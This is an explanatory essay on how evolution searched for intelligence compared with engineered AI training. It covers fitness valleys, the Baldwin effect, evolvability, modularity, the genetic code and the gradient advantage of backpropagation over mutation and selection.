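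Sex can help or hinder a crossing. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, analysed a valley with two mutations at different places in the genome. They found that a little reshuffling between the two places can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude, because it brings together mutations from different individuals. Frequent reshuffling breaks up the useful pair, and if A is also substantially harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never acquires the pair.

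### Selection without foresight

Fitness valleys are hard to cross because selection favors a mutation only for its present effect. A mutation does not spread faster because it could lead to better reasoning a thousand generations later. In Lenski's citrate-using flask, the earlier mutation that made citrate use possible must have spread by luck or because it had some other benefit, since no cell could yet use citrate. Lineages can inherit traits that make useful variation more likely, but selection on those traits also depends on offspring that already exist.

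An immediate benefit can also draw a population away from a better design. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) modelled populations that could either take an immediately useful mutation or cross a fitness valley to a fitter genome. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate improvement, even when it led to a dead end. A deceptive objective can mislead engineers in a similar way, but they can return to an earlier version when they notice the mistake.

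Organisms can avoid some fitness valleys by varying in ways their genes do not fix. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* describes a model in which cells can switch to a state where the intermediate mutation is harmless. At the right switching rate, the wait for the best genome falls by many orders of magnitude. Learning is a more flexible way for an organism to change without changing its genes.

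### How learning turns a needle in a haystack into a slope

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning during life could guide evolution. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a deliberately extreme computer model. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings gave any benefit, so a nearly correct network was no better than a completely wrong one. Without learning, selection could not favor any network over another until an organism had all 20 connections right by chance.

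Each connection had its own gene, with three possible versions. A 1 made the connection present, a 0 made it absent, and a ? left it as a switch that the organism could set during its life. The correct network had all 20 connections present. The population had 1,000 organisms, and their genes started as 25% 1s, 25% 0s and 50% ?s. Each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and stopped if it found the right setting. An organism that succeeded after i guesses had a fitness of:

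fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

An organism born with the right answer had a fitness of 20, one that found it after 100 guesses had 18.1, and one that never found it had 1. An organism with a single 0 could never succeed. Fitter organisms were more likely to reproduce, and each child took part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. Children inherited the ?s but not the settings their parents learned.

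Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the average fitness of organisms with different numbers of ?s and no 0s:

| Number of ?s | Chance that one guess is right | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guess needed | 20.0 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.0 |

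Learning thus created a slope around the single fitness peak. An organism with twelve 1s and eight ?s usually found the answer during its life, so it left more offspring, and its correct genes became more common. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

The 0s disappeared quickly. Turney reports in *How to Shift Bias* that after 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were ?s. An average organism with that mix has a fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 in a population that cannot learn. The whole run used 50,000 organisms, about one twentieth of the number of possible settings. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

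Learning reduced the number of organisms but not the number of guesses. In Harvey's version, successful organisms typically emerged between generations 5 and 15. Before that, nearly every organism used all 1,000 guesses, so the population made almost 5 million guesses in its first five generations, about five times the number of possible settings. An engineer who could test the settings directly would have needed fewer trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a guess takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism, which is reasonable for animals. But the evolution anchor counts the computation that brains do, including while learning, so having fewer lives doesn't necessarily reduce the total.

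*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) questioned what Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had shown. Santos and colleagues ran it without learning, starting with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and the correct genome took over in 14 of 100 runs. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break up the correct genome too often for it to spread, but Santos and colleagues calculated that it would leave, on average, slightly more than one descendant with the same genome per generation.

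The effect of learning depends heavily on the starting mix of genes. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) used the original mix, in which a quarter of the genes were correct, and ran the model until every genome was identical. With learning, the correct genome took over in about 17% of runs. Without learning, the estimated chance was about one in 10 million. When learnable genes (?s) were rare at the start, learning reduced the chance of success.

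Fontanari and Santos also argue that the 1987 run showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, because many ?s remained. Selection for the last few 1s is weak, since an organism with five ?s already has a fitness of 19.4. Harvey showed that genetic drift can then make some ?s permanent. Allowing each organism about 250 guesses instead of 1,000 would have given the correct genome a better chance, because when learning is very easy, a nearly correct genome does almost as well as a correct one.

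The effect also requires an organism to recognise the right answer when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that their single peak was unrealistic, and that learning of this kind is of little interest to biologists who think natural landscapes already have gentle slopes. Santos and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there appeared to be no clear evidence of the effect in nature.

### What engineers can do instead

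An engineer can often test parts separately. If Hinton and Nowlan's 20 connections came in four groups of five, and each group had its own test, there would be only 32 settings to try per group, or 128 in total, instead of 1,048,576. Hinton and Nowlan designed their puzzle to rule out such tests. To test the parts of an intelligent system this way, the engineer would first have to know what each part should do on its own.

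Engineers can also build parts that do not work yet. A programmer who suspects that changes A and B are useful only together can make both and test the pair, even if A alone is harmful. The programmer still has to pick the right pair, and a thousand possible changes give 499,500 pairs, so this freedom helps most when the programmer has good reasons to try a particular few.

Engineers can abandon a design that has reached its limits. Language model developers moved within a few years from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, which can process many words at once. They did not need a series of working hybrids between the two.

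These freedoms are difficult to turn into a saving on the evolution anchor. The last waiting time in the table is a million times longer than the first, but this difference doesn't measure waste, because a population facing a valley would usually have evolved in some other direction. The viability constraint mainly limited which designs evolution could reach. An engineer can search a wider range of designs, but most of them don't work at all, whereas every design in an animal's ancestry at least kept an animal alive.

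Existing methods and hardware also constrain engineers. AI chips multiply large grids of numbers quickly, and developers have spent years writing software for designs that depend on this. A new design that needs different operations will run slowly on those chips, and companies have little reason to build other chips until the design has shown good results. This resembles a fitness valley, since the new design and the new chip may be worthwhile only together. A new design also competes with older ones that developers have already tuned, so its early versions may look worse even if it is better in the long run.

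A model that needs ten times as much computation for each answer may also lose money even if it is more capable, much as a larger brain often didn't bring enough benefit to make up for the energy it used. Because testing an idea at full scale can require an expensive training run, developers have a reason to make small changes to a method that already works. But these limits are looser than the viability constraint. A company can use the income from one product to support an unprofitable prototype for years, and if the prototype fails, the company still has its earlier designs.

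## How evolution improved its own search

Most calculations of how slowly natural selection works treat mutation as a fixed source of random changes. Mutations do arise regardless of what an animal needs, but their effects depend on the organisation of the genome and on how the body grows, and both of these evolved. In Darwin's finches, for example, many different mutations can alter the amount of one signalling molecule in the growing beak, and the result is usually a beak of a different shape that still works. A search needs far fewer tests when its random changes often produce working alternatives. If evolution got better at searching in this way, engineers have less room to improve on it than those calculations suggest.

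### Evolvability and the dispute over its origin

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. In 1996 Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg described it as the ability of random variation to sometimes produce an improvement, and argued that it depends on the genotype-phenotype map, the rules by which genetic changes become changes in the body. Two years later Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart pointed to cell features that make useful changes easier, such as loose links between processes, which let one process change without damaging the others. They later developed this into a theory of facilitated variation, which Parter, Kashtan and Alon summarise in *Facilitated variation* as the idea that the design of organisms channels random genetic changes in potentially useful directions.

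Biologists disagree about why organisms are evolvable. Because selection has no foresight, evolvability may be only a by-product of features that spread for other reasons.

The alternative is second-order selection, in which a variant spreads because of the useful mutations it helps cause. Suppose a bacterium has a broken DNA repair gene and so makes more copying errors. If one of those errors is useful, the bacteria that carry it multiply, and the broken gene spreads with them. Experimenters have seen this many times in microbes. It is a crude form of evolvability because the broken gene also raises the rate of harmful errors.

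Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. The strains that eventually took over had at first been less fit than the ones they replaced. Their early mutations happened to leave more room for later improvement, and in a large asexual population they had time to benefit from it. But Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was little experimental evidence of natural selection acting on evolvability itself.

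### How sex combines improvements

Sex has the clearest experimental support of the ways evolution might have improved its search. Suppose that 10% of a population of 100,000 yeast cells carry useful mutation A, and another 10% carry useful mutation B. If all the cells mate at random and reshuffle their genes, about 500 of the next generation will have both. Without sex, a cell with A can get B only through a new copying error. If the chance of that error is 10^-8 per birth, it would occur among the 10,000 carriers of A about once in 10,000 generations. Sex thus relieves clonal interference, and the same reshuffling gives MacKay's model its high speed limit.

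Sex also separates good mutations from bad ones by reshuffling genes, so some offspring inherit the useful mutations without the harmful ones. Without sex, a useful mutation that arises in a cell with several harmful ones may disappear along with them, or may spread and carry them to the whole population.

Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai tested both effects in 2016 with baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They grew six populations that mated every 90 generations and 12 that never mated, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. After about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations had gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones. They then sequenced samples taken every 90 generations from four populations of each kind, and found an average of 44 new mutations per population.

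In the asexual populations, mutations became more or less common in groups. A mutation that altered a protein was about as likely to spread to every cell as one that didn't, which suggests that selection could not separate the two kinds. Fewer mutations spread to every cell in the sexual populations, and nearly all of those altered a protein. The researchers also measured the effects of individual mutations. They found harmful ones that had spread to every cell of an asexual population because they were inherited together with useful ones, but found none in the sexual populations.

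In *Sex accelerates adaptation*, Goddard calls this the long-awaited confirmation of the classic theory, but he also lists the experiment's limits. The yeast had one copy of each chromosome, while most sexual species have two. The researchers mainly tracked changes to single DNA letters, and it is unclear how the result carries over to complex environments.

Recombination mostly overcomes a limitation engineers never had, the inability to combine separate improvements. Engineers can choose which improvements to combine, whereas sex mixes genomes without regard to which parts are worth keeping. Programmers who want random mixing can add it to an evolutionary algorithm with a few lines of code, as Hinton and Nowlan did in their model of learning.

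### Why modular designs adapt faster

A system is modular if it consists of parts that work mostly independently. *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay on why living things are modular, gives the example of a fly in which changing specific genes turns the antennae into legs. It contrasts this with ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which tend to produce systems where everything connects to everything else. Modularity should help a search, since a change to one module is less likely to break the others.

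Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when the environment keeps changing but continues to pose the same subproblems. They evolved simulated circuits of logic gates. One goal was to detect whether inputs x and y differed and inputs w and z also differed. The other was to detect whether at least one of the two pairs differed. Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how the results are combined. With a single fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit without separate modules, in one example with 10 gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it produced circuits of about 11 gates, with one module for each comparison and a third that combined the results. A few mutations to the third module were then enough to adapt to each switch.

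The switching also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, compared the number of generations that a random population needed to reach the same goal with and without switching. For their hardest circuits, switching between related goals was about 95 times faster, give or take 45. Harder goals gave larger gains:

speed-up ∝ (generations needed with a fixed goal)^0.7

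If one goal takes 1,000 times as many generations as another when both are fixed, this formula gives the harder goal a speed-up about 125 times larger. With switching, the harder goal therefore takes only about eight times as long as the easier one.

In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A system multiplies one input by a and another by b, then adds the results. Under the first goal, inputs of 1 and 1 must give 1, so any a and b with a + b = 1 work. Under the second goal, inputs of 1 and −1 must give 1, so a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both, and this solution is modular because the output depends only on the first input.

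With only the first goal, the system soon finds a pair of numbers that works. After that it hardly moves, because all such pairs are almost equally fit. They differ only in a small penalty for large numbers, which pulls the system slowly towards a = b = ½, where both inputs are mixed together. Switching the goal puts the system on a steep slope again, and repeated switching brings it to the one point that satisfies both goals.

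The speed-up depends on how the goals are related. When the goals changed at random and had no parts in common, evolution rarely sped up. A 2025 study by Frati, Cheney and colleagues also found that a changing environment can help or hinder evolution. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in ways that help, or how often they do. In the simulations, the researchers chose goals with common parts, so the result is a better guide to designing a curriculum than to the history of life.

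Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve without any change of goal. Connections between neurons take material and energy to build and use, so brains are under constant pressure to have fewer and shorter ones. They evolved small neural networks that looked at eight pixels and had to report whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and the right half. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other set, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured by the total squared length of their connections, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

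| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and less wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the typical best network | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score (0 is what chance would produce) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |

To measure evolvability, Clune and colleagues took networks that had perfect scores and changed the goal from detecting patterns on both sides to detecting a pattern on either side. The networks that had evolved with a wiring cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. When the goal changed in the opposite direction, the numbers were 12 and 222.5. The wiring cost made adaptation about 20 times faster. Selection in the original environment did not reward networks for having descendants that would adapt quickly, so evolvability emerged purely as a by-product.

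These networks were tiny, and the new goal used the same two sub-problems as the old one. Clune and colleagues also tried a problem that required information from all eight inputs and had no natural division. The wiring cost still increased modularity, but by less.

### The genetic code

The genetic code, a much older feature of life, also softens the effects of mutation. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and the code matches each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, to one of 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or a signal to stop. A one-letter change in a codon often has no effect or substitutes a chemically similar amino acid. For example, if the last letter of a codon for aspartate changes, the result is either aspartate again or glutamate, which is also acidic.

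Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested whether this could be luck. They kept the natural grouping of codons but assigned the 20 amino acids to the groups at random, which gives a large set of imaginary codes to compare with the real one. For each code they went through the possible one-letter errors and calculated:

cost = average of (polarity of the original amino acid − polarity of the replacement)²

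Polarity measures how an amino acid interacts with water, which strongly affects how a protein folds. When all errors counted equally, about one random code in 10,000 was better than the natural code. When the calculation gave more weight to the mistakes that cells make most often when building proteins, only one in a million was better.

The result is impressive but less relevant to evolvability than it seems. Because of how errors were weighted, the one-in-a-million figure mostly measures how well the code protects a cell from mistakes in building proteins. Each such mistake affects one molecule in one cell, and offspring don't inherit it. But the same protection also makes inherited mutations milder, and mild changes are more likely to be improvements than drastic ones.

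Critics objected that the natural code beat most alternatives on polarity but not on some other amino acid properties. The comparison also treated all random codes as equally likely, although the code probably grew in steps. If a new amino acid took over some of the codons of a chemically related one, similar amino acids would end up with similar codons without any selection against errors. Better codes also clearly exist, since one in a million of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of codons is still more than two trillion.

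Freeland and Hurst replied to the historical objection the same year in *Load minimization of the genetic code*, concluding that history does not explain the pattern. In *Early Fixation of an Optimal Genetic Code*, Freeland, Knight and colleagues (2000) considered only codes that seemed biologically plausible, and measured the similarity of two amino acids by how often one replaces the other in real proteins. On this test the natural code was at or near the best possible. But the measure is partly circular, because the code itself influences which replacements occur often. The code's resistance to errors is well established, but how much selection contributed to it remains uncertain.

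### Bacteria that evolved to evolve

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) provides the best evidence that selection can act on evolvability itself. The study used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can live as either of two types in an unshaken tube. One type makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists.

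The researchers required each lineage to switch back and forth between two cell types by mutation. They started a tube with a single mat-forming cell type, let it grow for six days, and looked for colonies that had lost the ability to make cellulose. One such colony started the next tube, which had three days to produce mat-formers again. A lineage that failed to produce the required type went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The selection experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

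This procedure selects the fastest-growing cells within each tube. It also selects between tubes, where lineages that switch reliably replace those that don't, so evolvability itself is an advantage. Without the replacements, all four groups would have died out early.

In two of the groups, the winning lineages had a broken DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. A third group died out after a mass extinction at the 48th switch. In the remaining group, the mutations at first occurred in many genes but became increasingly concentrated in one regulatory gene, which eventually accounted for 306 of 520 switches.

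In this gene, the bacteria had evolved a mutational switch. A seven-letter stretch of DNA could be accidentally duplicated, which garbled the rest of the gene and turned cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy restored the gene and turned production off. Repeated sequences tend to slip when a cell copies its DNA, so each additional copy made further changes more likely. With five additional copies, this type of mutation was about 10,000 times as frequent in this gene as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome stayed the same. Extinctions fell from 26% per switch to 10%.

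Several mutations created the switch. The earlier ones had made the cell read this gene about 30 times as often, which makes DNA more prone to errors. Each had spread because it helped cells at the time, by restoring the type that selection in the tube then favoured. Barnett and colleagues argue that this answers a common objection to selection on evolvability, that traits with only future benefits would disappear before the benefits arrived.

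The switch improved further when the researchers made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the sequence, cut the population 30-fold, and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16. Among switches from mat-forming to non-mat-forming cells, 21% of those that used the repeated sequence came with other mutations, compared with 6% of the rest. Some of these mutations raised fitness, which was an unexpected benefit. Cells that switched early probably had more time to improve in other ways.

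*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment shows only that it can be, under conditions that Barnett and colleagues call "contrived". They think such strict selection between lineages is rare in nature, except in microbes that must keep changing to escape a host's immune system. Many disease-causing bacteria have similar mutation-prone sites. Mammals with long generation times and small populations don't face such strict selection. The bacteria in the experiment were also returning to two states that their ancestors had already reached.

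### How much of the gap this closes

Evolvability does not change the evolution anchor, because the anchor is an estimate of the computation evolution used. The genetic code is more than three billion years old and sex is probably more than a billion years old, so both existed long before the first neurons. The anchor's 10^41 FLOP covers a search that already had these advantages, and leaves out whatever computation it took to produce them.

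Engineers who re-ran evolution on computers could do worse than nature, and need more than 10^41 FLOP, if their program mutated a poorly organised genome. In the simulations, evolution without a wiring cost adapted about 20 times more slowly, and evolution towards a fixed goal was up to about 95 times slower than with related goals, so a penalty of one or two orders of magnitude seems plausible even for small problems. If the 0.7 power law held, the penalty would be far larger for harder problems, because the speed-up would grow by another factor of about two million for a search a billion times longer. But nobody has tested the law at close to that scale, and the goals would have to keep sharing parts throughout the search.

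Evolvability also weakens some of the arguments about evolution's handicaps. In the earlier example, a population of a million took an average of 10 billion generations to acquire two mutations that were useful only together, the first of which was harmful alone. If the second mutation fell in a hypermutable site like the one in *Pseudomonas*, its chance would be 10^-4 instead of 10^-8, and the wait would be about a million generations. But the site would already have to be in the right gene, and lineages get such sites by facing the same challenge repeatedly. Hypermutable sites are therefore much more useful for evading an immune system than for inventing a new kind of reasoning.

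Engineers can get most of these improvements without repeating the search that produced them. Clune and colleagues obtained modular networks by adding one term to their selection criterion. Programmers routinely write modular code, and software does not need the protection that the genetic code gives proteins against copying errors, because computers copy files almost perfectly.

The organisation of the genome as a whole is harder to replace. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum regards it as itself a valuable product of evolution's computation. In his view, the genome is a very compact program that captures much of the world's structure, which lets brains learn quickly and lets small genetic changes have sensible effects. If he is right, an engineer who starts with a random network lacks something that took much of the anchor's computation to produce.

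Hominin brains tripled in size, apparently without a major redesign, which gives his view some support. The developmental program they inherited must therefore have been unusually easy to scale up. An engineer also needs a design that is easy to scale up, but doesn't need to get it from a genome. Developers already enlarge a transformer by changing a few numbers in its specification, and the larger network usually trains well.

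## Gradient information against mutation and selection

Even when a genome's mutations are often useful, natural selection gives very little feedback on each one. An animal's life yields roughly one number, its count of offspring, which depends on all of its genes at once. Neural network training uses far more detailed feedback, because developers calculate how much a small change to each of the network's adjustable parameters would improve the objective. Together these values form the gradient, which has a billion entries for a network with a billion parameters.

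### How backpropagation works

Developers calculate gradients by backpropagation, which runs the network once and then works backwards from the error. Consider a network with only two parameters, w1 and w2:

h = w1 × input

output = w2 × h

error = (output − target)²

Suppose the input is 2, w1 is 3, w2 is 4 and the target is 20. Then h is 6, the output is 24 and the error is 16. The backward calculation has three steps:

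- The error rises by 2 × (24 − 20) = 8 for each unit of output.
- The output rises by 6 for each unit of w2, so the error rises by 8 × 6 = 48 for each unit of w2.
- The output rises by 4 for each unit of h, and h rises by 2 for each unit of w1, so the error rises by 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 for each unit of w1.

Both parameters should therefore go down, w1 slightly more than w2. The calculation produced the 8 once and used it for both parameters. In a large network, the parameters share nearly all of the work in this way. According to *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018), computing the whole gradient takes at most about five times as much computation as evaluating the objective once. The drawback is that it uses more memory, because the computer has to store every intermediate result, such as h, until the backward calculation needs it.

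Without backpropagation, a developer could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each parameter in turn and rerunning the network. For a billion parameters, that takes a billion runs plus one for the unchanged network.

### How the gap grows with the number of parameters

A simple model of mutation changes all n parameters at once by small random amounts. The cosine of the angle between this change and the gradient measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

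In a space with n dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any n mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its squared cosine with the gradient averages 1/n, and its cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. Half of all random directions make things worse. The table compares several ways of choosing a direction when n is one million and the results contain no noise.

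| Method | Runs of the network | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One random change | 2 | about 0.001 |
| Best of 1,000 random changes | 1,001 | about 0.003 |
| 1,000 random changes, weighted by their results and added together | 1,001 | about 0.03 |
| Every parameter changed in turn | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | computation of about 5 | 1 |

Keeping only the best of 1,000 changes discards the other 999 results, which is why adding them all together works ten times better.

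A longer step does not make up for a poor direction, because a random change also moves the system in other directions, along which it may already be well adjusted. If the objective curves equally in all directions, the best step in a random direction achieves on average only 1/n of the improvement of the best step along the gradient, where n is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, about a million random steps would be needed to match one gradient step.

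Nesterov and Spokoiny proved a more general result in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*. At each step, their methods pick a random direction, measure how much the objective changes over a short distance, and move in proportion to that change. These methods usually need at most n times as many steps as standard gradient methods, whether or not the objective is smooth. For smooth objectives, the expected error of a faster version shrinks in proportion to n²/k² after k steps, compared with 1/k² for the corresponding gradient method, so it takes about n times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

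This theorem limits how bad gradient-free search can be, but doesn't show that it has to be that bad. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, come closer to showing this. They studied noisy objectives, for which the error of a good method after k steps is at most about:

with gradients: R × G / √k

with pairs of function values: R × G × √n / √k

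R is the size of the region the method searches, and G is the typical size of the gradient. To cancel the extra √n, k must be n times larger. A proof also shows that, in the worst case, no method that sees only such function values can do better, apart from constant or logarithmic factors.

Both results assume a convex objective, one shaped like a single bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the best solution. The objectives of neural networks aren't convex, and neither is a fitness landscape with valleys. The worst case also assumes that all n parameters matter. If only 100 of a million parameters affect the objective, random changes to the others do no harm, and the penalty is closer to 100.

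Another assumption makes the results too favourable to natural selection. Duchi and colleagues' methods test two settings on the same random sample of data, so luck affects both tests equally, whereas two siblings may meet different predators and catch different diseases. Methods that get only one function value per sample converge more slowly.

### What selection can and cannot learn

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which abilities natural selection could produce with realistic populations in a realistic time. He uses "evolvable" to describe functions that selection can reach, not a lineage's capacity to vary.

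In his model, an organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of n proteins is present. Every combination has a best response, written +1 or −1, and the organism's genes determine its actual response. Then:

performance = average of (best response × actual response)

An organism's performance is 1 if it always responds correctly and 0 if it is right half the time. In each generation, the population tries a limited number of mutants, each in a limited number of experiences. If any mutants outperform the current type by a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about equally well may take over. The population, the number of generations and the number of experiences may all grow as fast as a power of n, such as n², but not exponentially. Selection depends only on total performance, so it can't use information about which experiences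 went wrong.

Valiant proved that some useful rules can evolve under these conditions. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when three particular proteins are all present, and every combination of proteins is equally common. An organism that always responds is wrong 7/8 of the time. If a mutation makes it respond only when the first protein is present, it is wrong 3/8 of the time. Requiring the second protein as well reduces this to 1/8, and requiring the third reduces it to zero. Each step improves performance, so selection can produce the rule.

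Natural selection can't find parity rules efficiently. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when an odd number of the proteins in some hidden set of 20 are present. An organism that has 19 of the 20 right is correct exactly half the time. So is an organism that has the whole set wrong, so selection can't favor one over the other. With 100 proteins to choose from, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets, a tenth of the number of lives that the evolution anchor covers. A learner that sees individual cases has a much easier task, because each case gives one equation about which proteins are in the set, and slightly more than 100 cases are usually enough to solve the equations.

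In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a rule and learns, with limited error, how well it matches the best responses on average. A mutant's performance is exactly this kind of average, so a learner can imitate evolution by making queries. Conversely, any learner of this kind can be turned into a set of genomes and mutations that lets selection learn the same functions. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two directions of the equivalence as separate theorems. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to cases in which the best responses gradually change.

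Parity is a poor example of the advantage of gradients, though. Feldman (2010) notes in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* that learning parities takes exponentially many statistical queries, whatever averages are queried. The gradient of an average error is an average over many cases, so gradient training that relies on averages of limited precision has the same difficulty.

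Linear separators are a better example. A linear separator multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total passes a threshold, roughly as one artificial neuron does. Efficient algorithms can learn linear separators from examples. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that Feldman proved them not even weakly evolvable if the same mutations must work however often each combination of inputs occurs.

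Even this limit depends on how fitness is measured. Feldman showed that if responses can vary by degree and performance depends on the squared distance from the best response, selection can learn anything learnable with general statistical queries. For a known distribution of conditions, he describes a process that moves closer to the target at every step, and calls it closely related to a form of gradient descent.

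We can infer little about the size of the discount from these results. Valiant's model treats n² as feasible, but for n = 1 million that is 10^12, so a search could be wasteful by many orders of magnitude and still count as efficient. The limits also apply to a single stage of evolution. Valiant suggests that evolution went through a series of targets, each made reachable by earlier stages and by the environment. For example, if the environment first rewarded the correct parity rule for two proteins, then for three, and so on, selection could build up a long parity rule one protein at a time.

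### Selection also follows a gradient

A population as a whole gets more feedback than one organism does. In 1979 Lande extended the breeder's equation to many traits at once:

change in average traits = G × β

β is a list with one number per trait, each measuring how much the logarithm of average fitness would rise if that trait's average increased slightly. It is a gradient of mean fitness. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and of how strongly the traits vary together.

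Suppose that G is 4 for brain size and 9 for body size, with a shared variation of 3, and that selection favours larger brains (β = 0.01) and smaller bodies (β = −0.02). In suitable units:

change in brain size = 4 × 0.01 + 3 × (−0.02) = −0.02

change in body size = 3 × 0.01 + 9 × (−0.02) = −0.15

Selection for smaller bodies can shrink brains even when selection also favours larger brains, because many of the genes that make a body smaller also make its brain smaller. The population still evolves toward higher fitness, but the genetic variances and covariances of its traits (the G matrix) change the direction it takes, and it can't evolve at all in directions where it has no heritable variation.

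A similar result holds for individual genes. Computer scientists use a rule called multiplicative weights to decide how much to rely on each of several options. In the example given by *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*, an investor follows the advice of many experts and slightly raises the weight of those who were right each day. For gene variants, the rule would be:

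new share = old share × (1 + η × payoff) / total for all variants

Here η is a small number that sets the speed. If two variants each have a 50% share and one has a 1% advantage, its share rises to about 50.25% in one generation. *Making the most of potential* shows that a special case of the rule is exactly the replicator equation, a standard formula for how the frequencies of competing types change.

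Erick Chastain and colleagues argued in 2014 that sexual reproduction under weak selection follows this rule. They treated each gene as a player in a game, with the average fitness of a variant's carriers as that variant's payoff. *Game changing mutation* objects that they did not show that the process converges or that it always raises fitness. In its own model of sexual populations, average fitness climbs at the fastest possible rate until it reaches a local maximum.

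Sex reshuffles genes, so the same lives provide evidence about many genes at once. "One number per life" is therefore accurate for an organism but too low for a population. A sexual population somewhat resembles the method in the table that adds together the results of all 1,000 random changes. If a million sites in the genome varied independently and luck played no part, 10,000 animals would give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.1. That is a hundred times better than one random change, but it takes 10,000 lives, and luck plays a large part in real lives, so the real figure would be lower. When a gene's effect on fitness is below the drift barrier, its part of the gradient is lost in the noise.

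### How many parameters evolution had to adjust

Natural selection searched among genomes, so n should reflect the size of the genome. The human genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and Worden allows only about 10 million bits for the design of the brain. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so using that number for n would overstate the penalty by a factor of at least 17,000, or at least 10 million if Worden is right. The penalty would be smaller still if evolvability made mutations fall mostly in useful directions.

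*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that trains a network. It argues that automated search is best for algorithms that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers. A learning algorithm, by contrast, follows a few simple principles but may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can judge it.

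Backpropagation mainly replaces the learning a brain does during its lifetime. Brains get more feedback than one number per life, because they can compare what they expected with what happened from moment to moment. Neuroscientists disagree about whether synapses change along something like a gradient. The advantage of backpropagation over natural selection therefore applies only to abilities that evolution had to build into the genome and that engineers can leave to training. Nobody knows what share of abilities that is.

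### Objectives without a gradient

Backpropagation requires an objective that changes smoothly with the parameters. Many choices in AI research don't vary smoothly. For example, a network can't have 12.001 layers, and there may be nothing halfway between two kinds of layer. Developers have to build the alternatives, train them and compare the scores, whether people or an automated search propose the designs. They usually get a few numbers from each training run, so at this level their feedback is fairly similar to natural selection's.

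The same problem occurs in training when the only feedback is whether a final answer is right. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many randomly varied attempts and backpropagation makes the words of the successful ones more likely. But the reward is one number for an attempt that may run to thousands of words, and it doesn't show which words mattered.

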